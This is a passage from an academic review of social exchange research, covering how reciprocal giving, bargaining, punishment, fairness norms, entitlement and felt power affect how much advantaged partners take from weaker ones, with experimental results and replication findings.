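Molm, Collett and Schaefer tested this explanation in 2006 by changing reciprocal giving, step by step, to be more like bargaining. They randomly assigned 40 undergraduates to four forms of exchange, with five men and five women in each. Each participant had two partners, A and B, and could deal with only one at a time. Both partners were computer programs, but participants believed they were people. Exchanges with B gave each side about 2 points. Exchanges with A were worth much more, but the program ensured that A received about 14 points for every 10 the participant received. After 100 rounds of bargaining or 200 of giving, participants rated A's fairness on a scale from 1 to 7.

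| Form of exchange | What the participant and A could do | How A came out ahead | Fairness rating compared with bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gifts | Give 14 points | Gave about 10 times for every 14 gifts | 1.9 points higher |
| Variable gifts | Give 10 to 18 points | Gave 4 points fewer than it had received | About 1.0 higher |
| Variable gifts at a cost | Give up to 6 points, which tripled in value, and keep the rest | Gave 1 point fewer than the participant had | About 0.7 higher |
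| Bargaining | Divide 24 points | Asked for about 14 | – |

With fixed gifts, A gained an advantage only by failing to give. With variable gifts, A chose to give less each time, and participants rated A almost a point lower. When givers could have kept every point they gave, the rating fell a little further. The steady decline across the four forms was statistically significant, but the remaining gap between variable gifts and bargaining was not. With ten people in each group, however, the experiment could easily miss a real difference of one point. Participants' ratings of the division of points declined in the same way as their ratings of A's behaviour, but less strongly, and their ratings of the procedure hardly varied.

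Participants also found the relationship more conflictual, and A more competitive, as the form of exchange came closer to bargaining. When the researchers took these perceptions into account, the form of exchange no longer had a significant effect on how fair A seemed. They had also considered whether conflict leads people to blame their partner, which then makes the partner seem unfair. People who blamed A did rate A as less fair, but blame did not explain the difference between the forms. Conflict seemed to make inequality feel unfair directly.

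This is good evidence that features of bargaining lower people's opinion of an advantaged partner, since the experimenters controlled those features. The evidence that conflict causes this is weaker. Participants answered the questions about conflict and fairness in the same questionnaire at the end, so some may have called A competitive because they had already decided A was unfair.

The fairness ratings also differed more than participants' behaviour would suggest. Making gifts variable or costly lowered A's rating, but participants still gave to A about as often, on 60 per cent of opportunities with variable gifts and 72 per cent when giving had a cost. Bargainers reached agreement with A only half as often as participants gave to A when gifts were fixed. A bargainer who dealt with B instead earned about 2 points rather than 10, losing roughly 16 cents each time.

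The researchers read these refusals as a protest and an attempt to restore fairness. They suggest that bargaining may make people care more about injustice because agreeing is a cooperative act, which feels wrong with a partner who seems unfair. But some participants may have failed to reach an agreement because they were holding out for better terms. A's program lowered its request by one point after the first offer, then repeated that lower request until the five rounds of offers ran out. A participant who kept asking for 12 points, expecting a real person to give in eventually, would have received nothing from A and looked the same in the data as someone who refused out of anger.

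### The theory of reciprocity

By 2010 Molm had combined these results in a theory of reciprocity, which explains why some forms of exchange produce stronger bonds of trust, affective commitment and solidarity than others. Neuhofer and colleagues list its three elements as the risk of non-reciprocity, expressive value and the salience of conflict. The risk that a gift will bring nothing back gives partners a chance to show that they can be trusted. Expressive value is what a returned gift means beyond its worth in points, as when a colleague's help shows that they value the relationship. A payment that a contract requires has little of this value, because the payer had no choice. Conflict weakens these bonds, and it is less salient when people give separately than when they negotiate.

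An earlier version of the theory also covered generalised exchange. Generalised, reciprocal and negotiated exchange differ in whether someone can receive without giving in the same transaction, and in whether the return comes from the recipient. In their 2007 experiment, Molm, Collett and Schaefer found the most solidarity in generalised exchange, less in reciprocal exchange and least in negotiated exchange, as they had predicted. Someone who gives to a person who will never repay them takes the greatest risk, and any help they get from someone else is clearly not a payment.

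Expressive value had little influence when people had to choose between exchange relations. In another 2007 study that Neuhofer and colleagues describe, Molm, Schaefer and Collett had participants choose between two relations that differed in the points they offered and in their symbolic value, which includes expressive value and the reassurance of a predictable partner. Participants chose mainly by expected points, possibly because they could see the points from the start, while symbolic value becomes apparent only after repeated exchange. If so, someone in A's position would leave for the better offer early on, before there was enough symbolic value to keep them.

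### Whether giving or agreeing binds people more

Lawler's affect theory, which traces attachment to shared credit for a joint success, leads to nearly the opposite ranking from that of Molm's group. When Lawler, Thye and Yoon compared the forms of exchange in 2008, productive exchange produced the strongest emotions. Feelings were also fairly strong in negotiated exchange but weaker in reciprocal exchange. Lawler thought that generalised exchange lacked an emotional foundation, although Molm's group had found the most solidarity there. Lawler and his colleagues suggested that differences between the questionnaires might explain some of the disagreement, since one group's concentrated on conflict and the other's on joint tasks.

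The sociologist Ko Kuwabara proposed in 2011 that both were right under different conditions. Bargaining should bring people together if they see it as a cooperative task, and drive them apart if they see it as a contest. In one of his two experiments, which Neuhofer and colleagues summarise, people either gave each other gifts, bargained in a way that emphasised the conflict, or bargained in a way that played it down. Cohesion was highest after cooperative bargaining, lower after gift-giving and lowest after competitive bargaining.

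Kuwabara varied how competitive the task was, not how much power people had, but his result suggests where each theory should apply. Two workshops of equal standing that plan a joint product are likely to see their negotiation as cooperative, so by Lawler's reasoning, negotiating should strengthen their relation more than exchanging favours would. In the three-person line, A gains at B's expense, and both have seen the price move as C bids, so it would take a lot of framing to make their negotiation feel cooperative. Lawler also allows for conflict when bargaining partners are unequal. For an advantaged person, reciprocal giving should therefore usually produce stronger attachment than negotiation.

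People often give to and bargain with the same partner. Researchers who study organisations use the term embeddedness for the idea that business takes place within social relationships. *Forms of Exchange and Integrative Bonds* (Melamed, Whitham and Molm, 2012) defines an embedded business relation as one form of exchange within another, usually bargaining within a relationship of mutual favours.

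In 2013 Molm and colleagues ran an experiment on relationships that mix giving with bargaining. They combined two theories, expecting giving to supply trust and solidarity and bargaining to supply a cooperative task. Only the bargainers benefited from the mixture, probably because giving lets people show goodwill in a way that a binding agreement does not. People who give to each other can already do this, so agreements add little. In 2006 Molm, Collett and Schaefer had recommended the same combination to reduce the sense of injustice that bargaining produces. They also recommended mediators, who make bargaining less direct.

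### Smaller inequality or more tolerable inequality

A sceptic might say that unequal power produces equally unequal outcomes when people give rather than negotiate, and that the weaker side fails to notice. Favours spread over months are hard to count, and Molm's explanation of why conflict is more salient in negotiated exchange depends partly on that difficulty.

In the 2006 experiment, Molm, Collett and Schaefer asked participants how equal their exchanges with A had been. The answers did not differ significantly between the four forms of exchange, and participants in every group correctly saw that A had gained more. Those who gave thought A fairer because they judged the same imbalance differently, not because they had failed to notice it.

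But participants had unusually good information. The screen showed them their gains after each round, they knew how many points they and their partners had received, and they dealt with only two partners. Outside the laboratory, people who help a dozen colleagues over several years have no running total and may well miss an imbalance that the participants saw.

The 2006 study also cannot show whether real people use less power when they give, because the experimenters programmed A to gain the same advantage in every form of exchange. The evidence that they do is the lower average power use in the 1999 study and the smaller inequality in the 2000 study. In her overview of the programme, *Power, Trust, and Fairness*, Molm (2003) concludes that reciprocal exchange produces weaker power use than equivalent negotiated exchange.

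The average can include networks where the difference is small or absent, and the mixed support for the 1999 predictions is a reason not to assume the same reduction in every network. The rules for giving probably matter too. In the three-person example, A has to give 12 points to somebody in every round and gains nothing by keeping them, which limits how much A can take. If givers could keep what they did not give, as in the version with costs, A would profit directly from every point withheld, and the gap between the two forms might shrink. Testing this would require people to play A's position in that version, because the 2006 study used a program in that position.

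Givers' tolerance of unequal terms also affects how much inequality builds up in total. Suppose a weaker person gets 10 points and a stronger one 14 each time they deal with each other, and the weaker person can otherwise earn 2 points with somebody else. If the weaker person bargains, resents the terms and accepts in only 30 of 100 rounds, they earn 440 points and end up 120 behind the stronger person. If they give instead, and keep doing so for 60 rounds, they earn 680 points and end up 240 behind. The weaker person is better off in the second relationship, even though the gap is wider.

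## Punishment and the fear of retaliation

People who dislike a partner's terms can refuse a deal or give less often, but both responses only withhold a benefit. Outside the laboratory, partners can often harm each other as well. A workshop can pass a factory's designs to a competitor, and the factory can tell the workshop's other customers that its parts crack. Coercive power is this capacity to impose losses on a partner. Molm (1997) points out in *Punishment and coercion*, a chapter of her book *Coercive Power in Social Exchange*, that the early theorists left it out of exchange theory, Homans and Blau explicitly and Emerson by implication.

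Fear of retaliation could keep the factory from using its coercive power against the workshop. It could also lead the factory to pay the workshop more than it has to, because a supplier who feels cheated could do damage.

### Why people seldom punish

Molm spent ten years on experiments about coercive power. *An experimental setting for studying power in exchange relations* (Molm, 1997) describes how undergraduates sat alone in small rooms and used computers to raise or lower other participants' earnings by small amounts. They did not bargain, and they could both reward and punish the same partner. The first five experiments compared advantages in reward power, the kind of power in all the examples so far, with equivalent advantages in coercive power.

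Participants in every position rarely punished anyone. Emerson had assumed that people who have power will use it, but Molm (1997) argues in *The structural determination of power use* that this holds only for reward power. In reciprocal giving, A's advantage over B is a by-product of A's gifts to C. If A can also subtract points from B, nothing A does with C will subtract them, so A has to decide to punish B and needs a reason.

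People usually punish a partner for not giving enough. B already gives to A in every round, so A has little to gain by punishing B. B receives a gift only every other round and could hope for more. In *Conclusions and implications*, Molm finds that people punish when the structure makes rewards hard to get, and that they do so deliberately, to change what a partner does. So when someone in A's position does not punish, they may not be showing restraint, because they already get what they want.

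Molm tested this explanation by creating conditions in which having an advantage in either kind of power led people to use it. The two kinds then had equivalent effects on who received how much, so coercive power does not seem to be inherently weaker.

Punishing well also takes skill. B has to notice each time A fails to give, punish only that failure, and stop when A gives again. A lack of skill might explain clumsy punishment, but not why people with a strong incentive to punish rarely did so, or why they gave up before it could affect the partner. Molm (1997), in *Dependence and risk*, attributes both to the risk of punishing and the fear of loss.

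Suppose that B receives 6 points per round from A on average and starts subtracting points from A whenever A gives to C. If this works, A gives to B in every round and B gains 6 points per round. If it fails, A drops B and B loses 6. B should try it if the chance of success is above one-half. But people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains. If B weighs a loss twice as heavily as an equal gain, the chance of success has to be above two-thirds. If A would also subtract 6 points per round from B in return, it has to be above 80 per cent. B wants more from A, and has so much to lose, because B has no other partner.

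Fairness norms also held people back. Molm notes that people judge what they receive against what they expect, and become angry when it falls short. Someone used to occasional neglect may accept another missed gift but see a deduction from their earnings as unfair, so anyone considering punishment has to expect anger.

Molm (1997) reports in *The effects of coercion* that when experimenters removed the risk of retaliation, people punished more and coercive power became more effective. Fear of retaliation therefore suppressed punishment, but mainly among people who had a reason to punish, who were often on the weaker side of the exchange.

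### Whether punishment deters or provokes

Many theorists have argued that coercive power works less well the more people use it, because punished partners become hostile and retaliate or withdraw. Molm expected it to work better with more use, reasoning that people who dislike losses so much that they are afraid to punish should also dislike them enough to change their behaviour when a partner punishes them.

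To test this, Molm had computer programs play the side with less reward power against participants who had more. The programs punished participants for not giving, but differed in how often and how severely. Participants gave more when the program punished more often, and they did not retaliate more or feel more hostile. Strong, consistent punishment produced the most giving and the least ill feeling.

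So a weaker partner can restrain a stronger one by punishing neglect every time. But people in the programs' position rarely did this. The programs could because they were not afraid and did not give up. The participants also could not leave. *A theory of coercion in social exchange* (Molm, 1997) limits its theory to settings where people can neither change the structure nor avoid a partner's punishments. A factory whose supplier sabotages its orders can look for another supplier, and the sabotage may make it do so sooner.

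Lawler, Ford and Blegen (1988), in *Coercive Capability in Conflict*, compared two theories of what happens in bargaining when both sides can hurt each other more. Bilateral deterrence theory predicts that each side becomes more cautious because it has more to fear. Conflict spiral theory predicts that each side comes to expect an attack and is tempted to strike first. Benard, Berg and Mize, in *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, count the results among the laboratory evidence for deterrence and contrast this evidence with studies of crime, in which aggressive people are attacked more often than others.

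Benard and colleagues thought the difference might lie in how easily people can arm themselves. In most experiments a participant's strength is fixed, whereas a person who loses an argument in a bar may come back with a gun. They ran two experiments, with 109 and 83 students in the analysis, in which pairs competed for 50 points. Each person either challenged or deferred:

- If one challenged and the other deferred, the challenger got all 50 points.
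- If both deferred, each got 15.
- If both challenged, one of them won 50 points and the other lost 100.

Participants could also pay to become stronger for one round, which they believed would raise their chance of winning a fight against a weaker opponent from 50 to 75 per cent.

With even chances, fighting loses 25 points on average, so it is better to defer to someone who is certain to challenge. A stronger person can expect to gain 12.5 points by fighting a weaker one. Fighting back is therefore barely worthwhile if strength costs 10 points, and not worthwhile if it costs 25 or 75. The partners were in fact computer programs, some that always challenged and some that always deferred. The table shows how likely participants were to challenge a partner, depending on what that partner had done to them last time.

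| Cost of becoming stronger | Partner had challenged | Partner had deferred |
|---|---|---|
| 75 points | 46% | 58% |
| 25 points, first experiment | 70% | 73% |
| 25 points, second experiment | 55% | 60% |
| 10 points | 70% | 85% |

Aggression deterred people when strength cost 10 points. The differences at 25 points were in the same direction but were not statistically significant. Participants never challenged aggressive partners more often than peaceful ones, so the experiments produced no sign of revenge. The deterrent effect at 10 points came mostly from a greater willingness to attack partners who had deferred. This suggests that, for a weaker party, a reputation for putting up with everything may be more dangerous than one for hitting back. Benard and colleagues caution that a game about points may not arouse the moral outrage behind much real revenge. They also paid everyone $15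 regardless of points, although participants believed that their points mattered.

### The power-to-take game

None of these experiments measured how much a powerful person takes from someone who can punish greed. Economists study this with the power-to-take game, which has no network and no rival partners. A proposer can claim any share of what a responder has earned. The responder can then destroy any part of those earnings before the transfer, which reduces what the proposer receives.

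If both have 1,000 points and the proposer takes 60 per cent of the responder's, the proposer ends with 1,600 and the responder with 400. If the responder destroys everything, the proposer ends with 1,000 and the responder with nothing, so the responder gives up 400 points to deprive the proposer of 600. The more the proposer takes, the less the responder gives up by retaliating and the more the proposer loses. If the proposer takes 30 per cent, the responder must give up 700 points to deprive the proposer of 300. If the proposer takes 90 per cent, the responder gives up only 100 to deprive the proposer of 900. Still, a responder who cares only about points will never destroy any, and a proposer who is sure of this will take almost everything.

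*The Behavioral Impact of Emotions in a Power-to-Take Game* (Bosman and van Winden, 2000) reports an experiment with 39 pairs of participants, almost all students at the University of Amsterdam. Participants first worked for half an hour at a computer task that paid up to 15 guilders, about $7.50. Each pair then played once, and not even the experimenters could see who had done what. Proposers took 58.5 per cent on average. Eight of the 39 responders destroyed income, seven of them all or practically all of it.

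None of the 20 responders who lost two-thirds or less destroyed anything. Four of the 13 who lost 70 or 75 per cent did, as did four of the six who lost 80 per cent or more. As a result, proposers who took 65 to 67 per cent kept all of it, while those who took 70 per cent ended up with about 55 per cent of the responder's income on average, and those who took 80 per cent or more with about 28 per cent. The groups are small, but the results suggest that a proposer who cared only about money should have taken about two-thirds, which was also the median choice.

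The threat of punishment can therefore explain why most proposers did not take everything, but they could still keep most of what was available. Nine proposers took 40 per cent or less, which was more cautious than the responders' behaviour required. Fairness may explain some of this caution, but so may uncertainty, since people who played only once could not know how much a responder would tolerate.

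Responders who destroyed income did so out of irritation and contempt, according to their own ratings of their emotions. Anger makes the threat more credible, since a calculating responder would see that destroying money does not recover what was taken. It also makes the threat hard to predict, because how likely responders were to punish depended on how much they had expected the proposer to take, which the proposer could not see.

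Punishment may also restrain proposers by making them feel ashamed or guilty. Reuben and van Winden (2010), in *Fairness Perceptions and Prosocial Emotions in the Power to Take*, had people play twice, with a different partner each time so that nobody could build a reputation. Proposers who had taken more than they themselves thought fair felt more shame and guilt, especially if the responder punished them, and those who felt this strongly took less the second time. Proposers who had escaped punishment and strongly regretted their choice took more the second time, having learned that they could have taken more the first time.

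### Free retaliation and the option to give

In the basic game, responders can punish only by hurting themselves. *Deterring Exploitation* (Drouvelis, Hanaki and Shimodaira, 2024, revised June 2026) examines what happens when punishment is free, and whether it matters that the proposer could have been generous. In the experiment, 328 students at the University of Osaka played the game once, each with 1,000 yen (then worth between $6 and $9) from an earlier task.

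There were three versions besides the basic game. In one, the proposer could either take from the responder or give the responder some of the proposer's own 1,000 yen. In another, the responder could destroy the proposer's original 1,000 yen at no cost, instead of destroying their own money. The third combined both changes. The table shows what each person ends with when the responder can retaliate at no cost, with the proposer's amount first.

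| What the responder destroys | Proposer takes nothing | Proposer takes 60% | Proposer takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,600 and 400 | 2,000 and 0 |
| All of the responder's own money | 1,000 and 0 | 1,000 and 0 | 1,000 and 0 |
| All of the proposer's original money | 0 and 1,000 | 600 and 400 | 1,000 and 0 |

Responders used free retaliation, but it did not lead proposers to take less on average unless they could also give.

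| Version | Average share taken | Proposers who took anything | Responders who destroyed anything | Proposer's average earnings (yen) | Responder's average earnings (yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 54% | 39 of 43 | 6 of 43 | 1,449 | 458 |
| Option to give | 61% | 36 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 1,388 | 375 |
| Free retaliation | 59% | 34 of 41 | 30 of 41 | 951 | 406 |
| Both | 36% | 23 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 954 | 630 |

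The averages in the first column count gifts as negative amounts taken. In the version with free retaliation alone, proposers took about as much on average as in the two versions without free retaliation, but they ended with less than the 1,000 yen they started with.

The evidence that the combination reduced taking is moderately strong. A test across all four versions gave a p-value of 0.040, so differences at least this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time if the versions had no effect. Proposers in the combined version took significantly less than those who had only the option to give (p = 0.023) and those who faced only free retaliation (p = 0.018). The difference from the basic game missed the usual 0.05 threshold in the same kind of test (p = 0.073) but met it in a regression on the amounts that proposers gained through their own choices (p = 0.034). The evidence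 that the combination worked better than either change alone is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved on the basic game.

Drouvelis and colleagues attribute the result to proposers' expectations. People generally think worse of taking from someone when one could have given instead. Proposers who could give would therefore expect harsh punishment for taking, and would find the threat credible because punishment was free. Without the option to give, taking looks less objectionable, so proposers might expect responders to let it pass. When retaliation is costly, they might expect little of it either way. The researchers also estimated that proposers gave similar weight to the responder's earnings in all four versions. On this reading, proposers in the combined version took less because they expected punishment, not because they were kinder than the others.

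If so, the proposers who faced free retaliation alone misjudged their partners. Responders in that version destroyed about as much as those in the combined version, after controlling for how much the proposers had taken. Proposers could not learn this because they played only once. The explanation depends on what proposers believed, and Drouvelis and colleagues leave a more direct study of beliefs and norms to future work.

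The payoffs may also help explain this, because free retaliation can destroy the proposer's original money but not what the proposer has taken. A proposer who takes everything is therefore guaranteed at least 1,000 yen, the same amount as one who takes nothing and is not punished. One who takes 60 per cent may end with 600. For someone who fears retaliation and cares only about money, taking everything is safer than taking a moderate amount. Proposers who faced free retaliation chose the extremes of 0 and 100 per cent more often. Those who took anything took 72 per cent on average, compared with 59 per cent in the basic game, although differences in this average across the four versions were not significant.

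The option to give may also have offered protection. A responder who destroys all of the proposer's money also destroys the gift, so if the gift is 100 yen, full retaliation costs the responder 100 yen. In the combined version, 12 proposers gave something, about 11 per cent of their money on average, and five neither gave nor took. With free retaliation alone, seven took nothing, so the increase in proposers who refrained from taking came mainly from those who gave. Small gifts are what one would expect from proposers trying to protect themselves against retaliation, but also from proposers who thought that giving a little was the decent thing to do.

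Even when punishment was heavy, proposers still gained somewhat by taking more. Across the four versions, each additional percentage point that a proposer took was worth 10 yen and was associated with about 7 yen of additional destruction.

### When a threat is credible enough to restrain

A threat of punishment restrains a powerful person if the possible loss, multiplied by the chance that the weaker person will inflict it, exceeds the gain from ignoring the threat. Suppose A in the three-person line can get 23 points from B, who can then do 8 points of damage. If A is sure that B will do this whenever B gets less than 9 points, A does no worse by taking 15. If A thinks the chance is only one-half, the expected loss is 4 points and A will not accept less than 19. Molm's participants seldom punished, so A might reasonably think the chance is much lower.

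A threat to punish is more believable when the weaker person would lose little by carrying it out, or is visibly angry. A public commitment can also help. In a gift-exchange game, where one person can reward another's generosity by giving something back, Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson found that punishment increased cooperation only when it was strong and people had publicly committed to it in advance. It worked by giving people a strong incentive, not by making them more inclined to return kindness. Weak punishment could make things worse, and the losses from punishing often outweighed the benefits. A workshop that hints at slow deliveries may therefore annoy the factory without restraining it, whereas a penalty clause that the factory has signed is more believable.

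The threat also has to depend on how the powerful person behaves. If B would do the same damage after an equal split as after a split of 23–1, the threat gives A no reason to split equally. Such a threat is harder to arrange with three people than with two, because C earns nothing in any round when A deals with B, and may feel cheated however generous A has been to B.

In a strong-power network, the weaker people's most obvious punishment is to refuse a deal, but competition among them makes refusal ineffective. If A and B were alone, B could reject a 23–1 split, giving up 1 point to deprive A of 23, much as people reject low take-it-or-leave-it offers in bargaining experiments. If C is also available, B still loses the point, but A deals with C instead. Reuben and van Winden note that people who make take-it-or-leave-it offers keep more for themselves when several responders compete. B and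 C could restore the threat only by refusing together, and each would be tempted to accept when the other refused.

A workshop that can leak the factory's designs does not face this problem, because the factory cannot limit the damage by buying the parts from a rival. For the same reason, the threat is still useful to a supplier that has already lost the order, and the factory may have most to fear from a partner it has just dropped.

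## Fairness norms and how advantaged people judge their own share

A factory owner with nothing to fear from a supplier may still pay more than necessary because a lower price would seem unfair. How far this protects the supplier depends on what the owner considers fair. People judge fairness by several standards, some of which favour the stronger side.

### Standards of fairness

Under an equality norm, people get equal shares, so two people dividing 24 points would get 12 each. Under an equity norm, shares are proportional to contributions. If one person puts 4 points into a project, the other puts in 8, and it produces 24, they get 8 and 16, each twice what they put in. Alwin's *Social Justice* (2018) also lists need, equality of opportunity and entitlement among the common standards. Under an entitlement standard, someone who acquired a strong position honestly may keep whatever it yields,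 even 23 points out of 24.

Distributive justice concerns who ends up with what, such as whether 16–8 is a fair division. Procedural justice concerns how the division comes about. Someone may accept 8 points after losing a coin toss for the larger share, but resent getting 8 if the other person simply announced the split. Interactional justice concerns how people treat each other during the exchange. A person who politely explains why they are asking for 16 points leaves a different impression from one who sneers at an offer of 12, even if both end up with 16.

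These kinds of justice can conflict. In the three-person line, A can defend a 23–1 division as procedurally fair, since B and C made their offers freely and A only accepted the better one. The same division is grossly unfair by the standard of equality.

### How unfair a share feels

In 1978 the sociologist Guillermina Jasso proposed a formula for how just a share seems to someone:

felt justice = ln (actual share / just share).

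The result is zero when people get what they consider just, positive when they get more and negative when they get less. The table shows the results for A and B, assuming both consider 12 points just.

| Division (A–B) | A's felt justice | B's felt justice |
|---|---|---|
| 12–12 | 0 | 0 |
| 16–8 | +0.29 | −0.41 |
| 20–4 | +0.51 | −1.10 |
| 23–1 | +0.65 | −2.48 |

At 16–8, each person is 4 points away from the just share of 12, but B feels the injustice more. According to Alwin, Jasso chose the logarithm because people consider a shortfall more unjust than a comparable excess. Under the formula, getting one and a half times the just share (18 points) is as unjust as getting two-thirds of it (8 points).

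When A's share rises from 20 to 23 points, A's sense of being overpaid grows by only 0.14, while B's sense of being underpaid grows by 1.39. Even if A took all 24 points, A's sense of being overpaid would reach only 0.69. Discomfort about being overpaid would therefore do little, on its own, to stop A from taking the last few points.

The result also depends on what each person considers just. If A believes someone in a strong position deserves 18 points, 23 points gives only +0.25, and an offer of 16 gives −0.12. A would feel slightly cheated by the 16-point offer, even though B considers that division unfair to B.

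When Alwin tested the formula in 1987 on people's satisfaction with their material well-being, a sense of injustice helped predict satisfaction, but the size of the measured departure from a just reward did not have the predicted effect. Alwin also doubts that most people calculate anything more precise than a general sense of justice. The formula also does not predict how many points someone would give up to correct an injustice.

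### Whether norms restrain or justify

Equity theory, which Elaine Walster and her colleagues developed in the 1970s, predicts that people in an inequitable relationship, including those who gain from it, feel distress and try to restore equity. Suppose A gets 16 points and B gets 8, but A thinks they contributed equally. A could restore equity by giving B 4 points. A could also decide that bargaining well was a contribution twice as large as B's, and so see the split as fair and keep all 16 points. Experiments that Alwin reviews show that people often reduce the tension by changing their view of who contributed what.

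In Cook and Emerson's experiment, powerful participants asked for less once they learned how unequal the earnings were. They seem to have given up some of their own earnings to make the split fairer. Fairness norms can also restrain powerful people who do not believe in them, if weaker people resist treatment they consider unfair.

Molm, Theron Quist and Phillip Wiseley tested this with computer programs that played the participants' partners. When the two sides had equal power, participants thought partners who withheld rewards or punished them were less fair than partners who returned what participants gave. They also thought punishment was less fair than equally one-sided withholding, and they resisted it more. In a 1994 experiment, the researchers varied structural power and the partner's strategy independently. The two tend to go together in ordinary exchange, which makes it hard to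 tell whether people resent a partner's position or conduct.

Molm notes in her 1997 book that people judge justice from their own point of view, so their judgments are subject to some of the same biases that affect their other choices.

People's position can bias their judgement of what is fair. Karen Cook and Karen Hegtvedt reported in 1986 that disadvantaged people are more likely to see inequalities that result from power as unfair. But advantaged people may still recognise unfairness to others. Hegtvedt and Killian (1999), in *Fairness and emotions*, found that the more pay participants received in a computerised negotiation, the fairer they thought the outcome was to themselves and the less fair they thought it was to others.

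Participants who considered the outcome fair to themselves were more satisfied with their pay but also felt more guilt, while those who considered it fair to others felt less guilt. So A may think 16 points is fair to A and still feel guilty about leaving B with 8. Hegtvedt and Killian measured how people felt after a negotiation, not what they would give up in the next one. In the power-to-take game, however, the proposers who felt strong shame and guilt took less the second time.

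Over time, both sides may come to accept the inequality. George Homans argued that people's ideas of what ought to be eventually follow what is. *The Role of Self-Evaluations in Legitimizing Social Inequality* (Sutphin, 2007) traces one explanation, the self-evaluation theory of legitimacy, to Richard Della Fave. According to this theory, people judge their own worth by the resources their position brings them. When A gets 23 points and B gets 1, A comes to have high self-regard and B low self-regard, so each sees their own share as fitting.

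John Stolte reformulated and tested this argument in 1983. It seems most likely to apply when people do not know why they are doing well. In Cook and Emerson's experiment, people in central positions did not know their position was strong, so they could easily have credited their high earnings to shrewd bargaining.

There is evidence that weaker people do not easily accept the use of power over them. In a 1996 study by Michael Lovaglia and Jeffrey Houser, discussed in *Social Exchange and the Maintenance of Order in Status-Stratified Systems*, the use of power made weaker participants feel bad, which reduced stronger participants' influence over them. Powerful people therefore gained status only if they seemed competent without provoking resentment.

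The experiment in which white men earned much more than African-American women, with both sides equally pleased, is an exception. The pairs had no other partners and held resources of equal monetary value, so the structure gave neither person an advantage. The researchers argue that participants brought in beliefs from the wider society about whose contributions are worth more. These beliefs both created the inequality and made it seem legitimate, while repeated agreement strengthened the relationship. People on both sides may therefore feel no injustice when an inequality matches what they already expect.

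### Earning the stronger position

People may feel freer to use an advantage they believe they earned. Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer tested this in two experiments in the 1980s. Pairs of participants bargained face to face over how to split $14, and if they failed to agree, one of them, the controller, could take $12. When the experimenters chose the controller at random, all 12 pairs split the money equally, so every controller accepted $7 when they could have had at least $12. In the later experiment, participants won the role in a game, and the experimenters told both people that the winner had earned it. Only 4 of 22 pairs split equally, and controllers took $12.52 on average.

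Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, extended the idea to situations without face-to-face bargaining. One person proposed how to divide $10. The partner could refuse in the ultimatum game, leaving both with nothing, but had to accept in the dictator game. Some proposers got the role by chance and others by scoring well on a current-events quiz. The researchers described the task either as dividing $10 or as a seller setting a price for a buyer.

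| Game | How proposers got the role | Description | Proposers offering $4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | Chance | Division | More than 85% |
| Ultimatum | Quiz | Sale | Less than 45% |
| Dictator | Chance | Division | About 20% |
| Dictator | Quiz | Sale | 4% |

The rows with a quiz also change how the task is described, which accounts for part of the difference. In the ultimatum game, the quiz alone significantly lowered offers when the task was described as a division (p = 0.04) but not when it was described as a sale (p = 0.21). It also significantly lowered offers in the dictator version of the sale (p = 0.01). The instructions told quiz winners that they had "earned the right" to their role, which could suggest that the experimenters expected them to use it.

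Demiral and Mollerstrom (2020), in *The entitlement effect in the ultimatum game*, failed to reproduce the entitlement effect in two laboratory experiments and one online, with more than 1,250 participants in all. Their result does not cover the dictator game, where there is stronger evidence that people treat earned money differently. In experiments, dictators offered nothing when they had earned the money being divided, and many gave more than half when the receivers had earned it.

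An equity norm can lead an advantaged person to take more or less, depending on who did the work. Experimenters usually assign positions in exchange networks at random, so nobody can reasonably claim to deserve a central one. Factory owners, by contrast, usually believe that years of effort put them where they are. If beliefs about merit weaken restraint, the experiments may make powerful people look more restrained than they are in business.

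### Whether power itself loosens restraint

Power may also change how much attention people pay to norms. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2000), in *Power, Approach and Inhibition*, linked low power to bad feelings, careful reasoning, inhibited behaviour, and attention to threats and to other people's interests. In the 2003 version, they argued that high power has the opposite effects, so powerful people pursue rewards more freely and are more likely to behave in socially inappropriate ways. By this account, B would think about what A considers fair, while A would mostly think about the points.

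Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003), in *From Power to Action*, tested whether power makes people more inclined to act. In one experiment, they told some participants that they would manage others in a building task. Before the task, everyone played a hand of simulated blackjack in which taking another card was the better choice but felt risky. Twelve of the 13 managers took a card, compared with 11 of the 19 subordinates. The difference would not have been statistically significant if one more manager had declined. The researchers also told the managers that their answers to a leadership questionnaire had won them the role, so some of their boldness could have come from feeling qualified rather than from having power.

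In another of their experiments, the researchers asked 155 business students to write about a time when they had power over someone, a time when someone had power over them, or their previous day. Some students then chose how many points to take from a common fund, and others chose how many of their own points to give to one. Students who had recalled having power took or gave an average of 6.3 points out of 10, compared with 5.4 for those who wrote about the previous day and 5.1 for those who recalled lacking power. The effect was similar for taking and giving, so power made people do more of whatever the situation invited rather than simply making them greedier.

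This could help explain why people use their power less in reciprocal giving, where acting means giving, than in bargaining, where acting means demanding more. But the students only remembered having power, and nobody in the experiment depended on them.

Later work with much larger samples has not reproduced some of the best-known findings. A 2006 paper by Galinsky and others reported that power made people worse at seeing another person's point of view, which would make it harder for A to notice how a 23–1 split looks to B. Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated one of the paper's experiments with 2,969 participants and found an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.77 in the original. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) found mixed results for a different experiment from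 the same paper. Its combined estimate was compatible with no effect or with a moderate effect in either direction.

A claim closer to disinhibition has also failed to replicate. Lammers, Stoker and Stapel reported in 2009, from 113 participants, that having influence over others and being free from others' influence each made people more inclined to pursue rewards. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* used 295 participants and found neither effect. *Social status and unethical behavior* (2023) reports two preregistered replications, with plans fixed in advance, that also failed to support the related idea that people of high social standing behave more selfishly.

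Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found the broad theory well supported when they combined 1,712 results from 813 samples, with nearly 270,000 participants, in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*. Power was linked more strongly to pursuing rewards than to ignoring threats, and mainly through how it made people feel. In the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), Tyler Sabey compares power to caffeine because it strengthens tendencies people already have, so powerful people are more likely both to help others and to be aggressive.

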